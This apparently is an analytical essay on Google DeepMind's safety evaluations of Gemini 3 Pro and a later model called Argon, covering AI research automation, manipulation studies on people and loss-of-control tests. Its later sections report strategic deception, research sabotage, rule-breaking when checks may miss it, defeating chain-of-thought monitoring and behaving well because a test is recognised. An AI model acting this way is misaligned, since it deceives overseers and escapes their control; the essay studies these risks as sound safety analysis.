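Automating the first 30% of the work makes the project 1.4 times as fast, while going from 60% to 90% makes it four times as fast as it was at 60%. Real projects also wait for computing power, so their speedups would be smaller. Still, the pace can look almost normal until models do a large part of the work, so an alert based on the share of work automated would give more notice than one based on speed.

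### RE-Bench and Gemini 3 Pro

For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind relied on scores from five RE-Bench tasks, with 16 two-hour attempts at each. To see how much the result depended on luck, it ran each task 24 times and used bootstrapping, which meant repeatedly drawing 16 of these runs at random and recording the best score in each draw. If a run can appear more than once in a draw, as is usual, the best of the 24 appears in about half of the draws, so a few good runs largely determine the score. This is fairly realistic, because a laboratory can keep its best result and discard the others.

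Gemini 3 Pro did about as well as the Gemini 2.5 models on three tasks and about twice as well on the other two. One of those two was to make a program for training language models run faster. The other, the Scaling Law Experiment, was to use small experiments to predict what would work best in a larger one. The score on that task is an average, so the improvement cannot be due to one lucky attempt.

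The overall score was still "substantially below" the unpublished alert threshold. From this result, Google DeepMind concluded that the model had reached neither the automation CCL nor the acceleration CCL. RE-Bench covers only a narrow part of what AI researchers do, so the company considers a low-scoring model unlikely to speed up AI progress much.

The conclusion about automation is the safer of the two. A model that falls short on tasks that take a few hours is very unlikely to replace a research team. But it could make the team much faster by writing code under supervision or suggesting experiments. RE-Bench does not measure this speedup because the model works alone.

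RE-Bench results still differed between models in November 2025, although only two of the five tasks clearly separated Gemini 3 Pro from its predecessors. Scores could also still rise, because they are measured relative to a human-written solution and can exceed it. The bigger problem as models improve is that even very high scores on such short tasks provide little evidence about performance on projects that take months.

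### Research inside Google DeepMind in 2026

For Gemini 4 Argon, Google directly assessed automation in its own research. It reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, and said that some components were becoming automated while humans remained involved. Zvi lists this assessment among three that were new with Argon.

The two findings closely match the two CCLs. Argon is not at the acceleration CCL if research has not sped up significantly from end to end, and it is not at the automation CCL if every team still needs people. Neither CCL was among the levels that Google said it could not rule out Argon approaching.

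The findings are compatible, because a laboratory that has automated 30% of its work is at most 1.4 times as fast under the assumptions in the table, and some of that gain may be hidden by normal variation in the pace of research. But a laboratory would also pass through partial automation on its way to the CCL. The growth rate of the automated share is the most useful figure for early warning. A rise from 30% to 60% between two assessments would be a reason to prepare at once, because another rise of that size would take the laboratory to 90%.

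A model should reach the alert threshold while both findings are still true, so neither finding shows whether Argon should have set off the alert for AI research. Outsiders are also less able to check than they were with Gemini 3 Pro. Another laboratory can run RE-Bench on a released model, but only Google can observe how its researchers work.

### Measuring manipulation on people

Google DeepMind distinguishes the harm of bypassing someone's reasoning from the harm that follows from what the person then believes or does. The Framework covers the second kind, so the company's main test measures whether people change their beliefs and behaviour.

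For Gemini 3 Pro, the company recruited 610 people in the UK through the online research platform Prolific. In the adversarial condition, 421 people talked to a chatbot that was instructed to persuade them of a position and could use manipulative techniques. The 189 people in the control condition read flashcards with common arguments for or against the position. Participants rated their opinion before and after, and the company measured whether they were willing to donate to a related cause or sign a petition.

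The study compared the groups using an odds ratio. In an invented example, 30% of the chatbot group and 20% of the flashcard group sign the petition. The odds of signing are 30 to 70 in the first group and 20 to 80 in the second, so the ratio is about 1.7. A ratio of 1 would mean that the chatbot had no advantage.

Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both significantly more effective than the flashcards on most measures, and the two models did not differ significantly from each other. The results did not come near the thresholds for an alert, so none followed.

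The similarity between the models is limited evidence that they are equally persuasive. Even if 421 people had talked to each model and about half had signed the petition, the difference would have had to be at least about ten percentage points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The study would probably have missed a difference of five points, which could matter in a national campaign.

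Comparing the chatbot with flashcards is cautious because flashcards cannot answer a reader's objections, so some of the chatbot's advantage may come from ordinary good argument. The study's conditions are otherwise far from those in the CCL, which concerns substantial changes in high-stakes situations over the course of a person's interactions with a model. People may be harder to influence about their savings or their vote than about signing a petition, but easier to influence after months of daily conversation than after one session with a chatbot.

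A separate test measured how often the models used manipulative cues. Gemini 3 Pro used them more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when instructed only to help a simulated user reach a decision. The company saw no evidence that this made it more effective. Effectiveness is a better basis for the alert than frequency, because the CCL concerns misuse and a malicious user can tell a model to manipulate people. Outside testers also tried about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy and found few overtly harmful answers. Their test measured what a model will write, so whether that writing persuades anyone still has to be tested.

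The company published another manipulation study in March 2026. Google DeepMind (2026) described its manipulation evaluations as the foundation for testing its models and said it would keep refining them. By October, its assessment of Argon against the manipulation CCL took up about 11 pages of Google's report, more than its assessments against the cyber and CBRN CCLs combined. Google could not rule out that Argon was approaching some CCLs, but manipulation was not among them.

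A late alert would probably do less damage in the manipulation domain than in the cyber domain. Google DeepMind expects harm from manipulation to develop more slowly and considers social defences against it viable, so there should be some time to react even after a model reaches the CCL.

### From exploratory levels to a tracked level

Loss of control is the risk that a misaligned model acts against its developers' intentions and they fail to stop it. Version 3.0 of the framework had two exploratory CCLs for this risk. The second was for models that could undermine human control even under monitoring.

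Version 3.1 turned the first level into the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL, which a model reaches once the company "cannot rule out" that it will significantly undermine human control. Google DeepMind now treats the same abilities as a source of significant harm and covers severe harm through the AI research CCLs. Formally, the level lost its alert threshold, since only CCLs have one.

The company's researchers had argued in 2025 that a model could cause severe harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions only if it had basic situational awareness and was as stealthy as the best humans. They built tests for both abilities. In one situational awareness test, a setting limits how much the model can write at a time, and the model must notice the limit and change its own configuration to finish its task. In one stealth test, the model works in customer support and can score higher by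 breaking rules if occasional checks do not catch it.

Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of the 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of the 4 stealth challenges, so Google DeepMind judged it below both exploratory CCLs. Many of its scores were lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, so there was no clear upward trend to extrapolate. Four stealth challenges are also very few for an early warning, because solving one more would double the model's score.

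The low scores mattered because outside testers had found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. The company's experts accepted that users might encounter this in rare situations, but thought severe harm very unlikely because the model's stealth and situational awareness were too weak. Testers also found it better than earlier Gemini models at sabotaging AI research, though it did not consistently carry out complex, multi-step sabotage.

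### Argon and the missing alert

Less than a year later, Google could no longer give that reassurance. In the passage that Zvi quotes, it could not rule out that Argon, without its safeguards, was approaching the TCL. When a company can no longer rely on a model lacking dangerous capabilities, it has to show that the model is unlikely to misbehave or that the company would notice if it did. Google therefore assessed Argon's alignment and the overall risk of losing control.

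The evidence on how well monitoring works is mixed. Google considers chain-of-thought monitoring one of its most effective techniques, and it avoids training models directly against its monitors so that the models do not learn to hide their reasoning. Argon's reasoning is readable by default, but according to Zvi, the model can often defeat this monitoring when it has an incentive to, though its performance on hard tasks then suffers somewhat. The second exploratory level covered this kind of ability until version 3.1 dropped it.

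Argon's good behaviour in tests is also hard to interpret, because the model often recognises that it is being tested. In one line of reasoning that Zvi quotes, Argon decides against hijacking a compiler, the program that turns source code into software, because it would become a famous example of deceptive AI in a research paper. The decision is right, but the reason gives little assurance about how Argon would behave if it expected no such paper.

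An alert threshold below the TCL might have brought some of this work forward. If the company had set an alert at two of the four stealth challenges, for example, it would have needed a response plan for any model that reached that level, even one still clearly below the TCL.

An alert threshold for the TCL could be useful because the TCL measures a different ability from the AI research CCLs above it in the same domain. A model could become very good at evading oversight long before it can replace a research team, and the Framework has no higher level for stealth that would then require stronger safeguards. A reasonable objection is that the TCL already warns of more severe risk, so an earlier warning would add false alarms. But Google has already reported that Argon may be "approaching" the TCL, which is the judgement an alert threshold would require, so making it a formal step would take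 little extra work.

Placing the threshold is the harder problem because the definition of the TCL is vague. Google DeepMind does not specify how much stealth is "enough", which oversight counts as "basic", or when a model undermines human control "significantly", and it has not tied the level to a number of challenges solved. The definition also depends on what the company knows. A model reaches the TCL when Google DeepMind "cannot rule out" the danger, so better evidence could put an unchanged model back below the level. Taken literally, the finding on Argon therefore contains two layers of uncertainty, because Google cannot rule out that the model is approaching a level defined by Google's inability to rule out a significant loss of control.

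Some of this vagueness is defensible. There are few tests, and models can recognise them, so an exact pass mark could give false confidence. The wording also rightly requires the company to show that a model is safe instead of waiting for proof that it is dangerous. But Google DeepMind could keep that burden of proof and still state in advance which results would be enough to rule out the danger.
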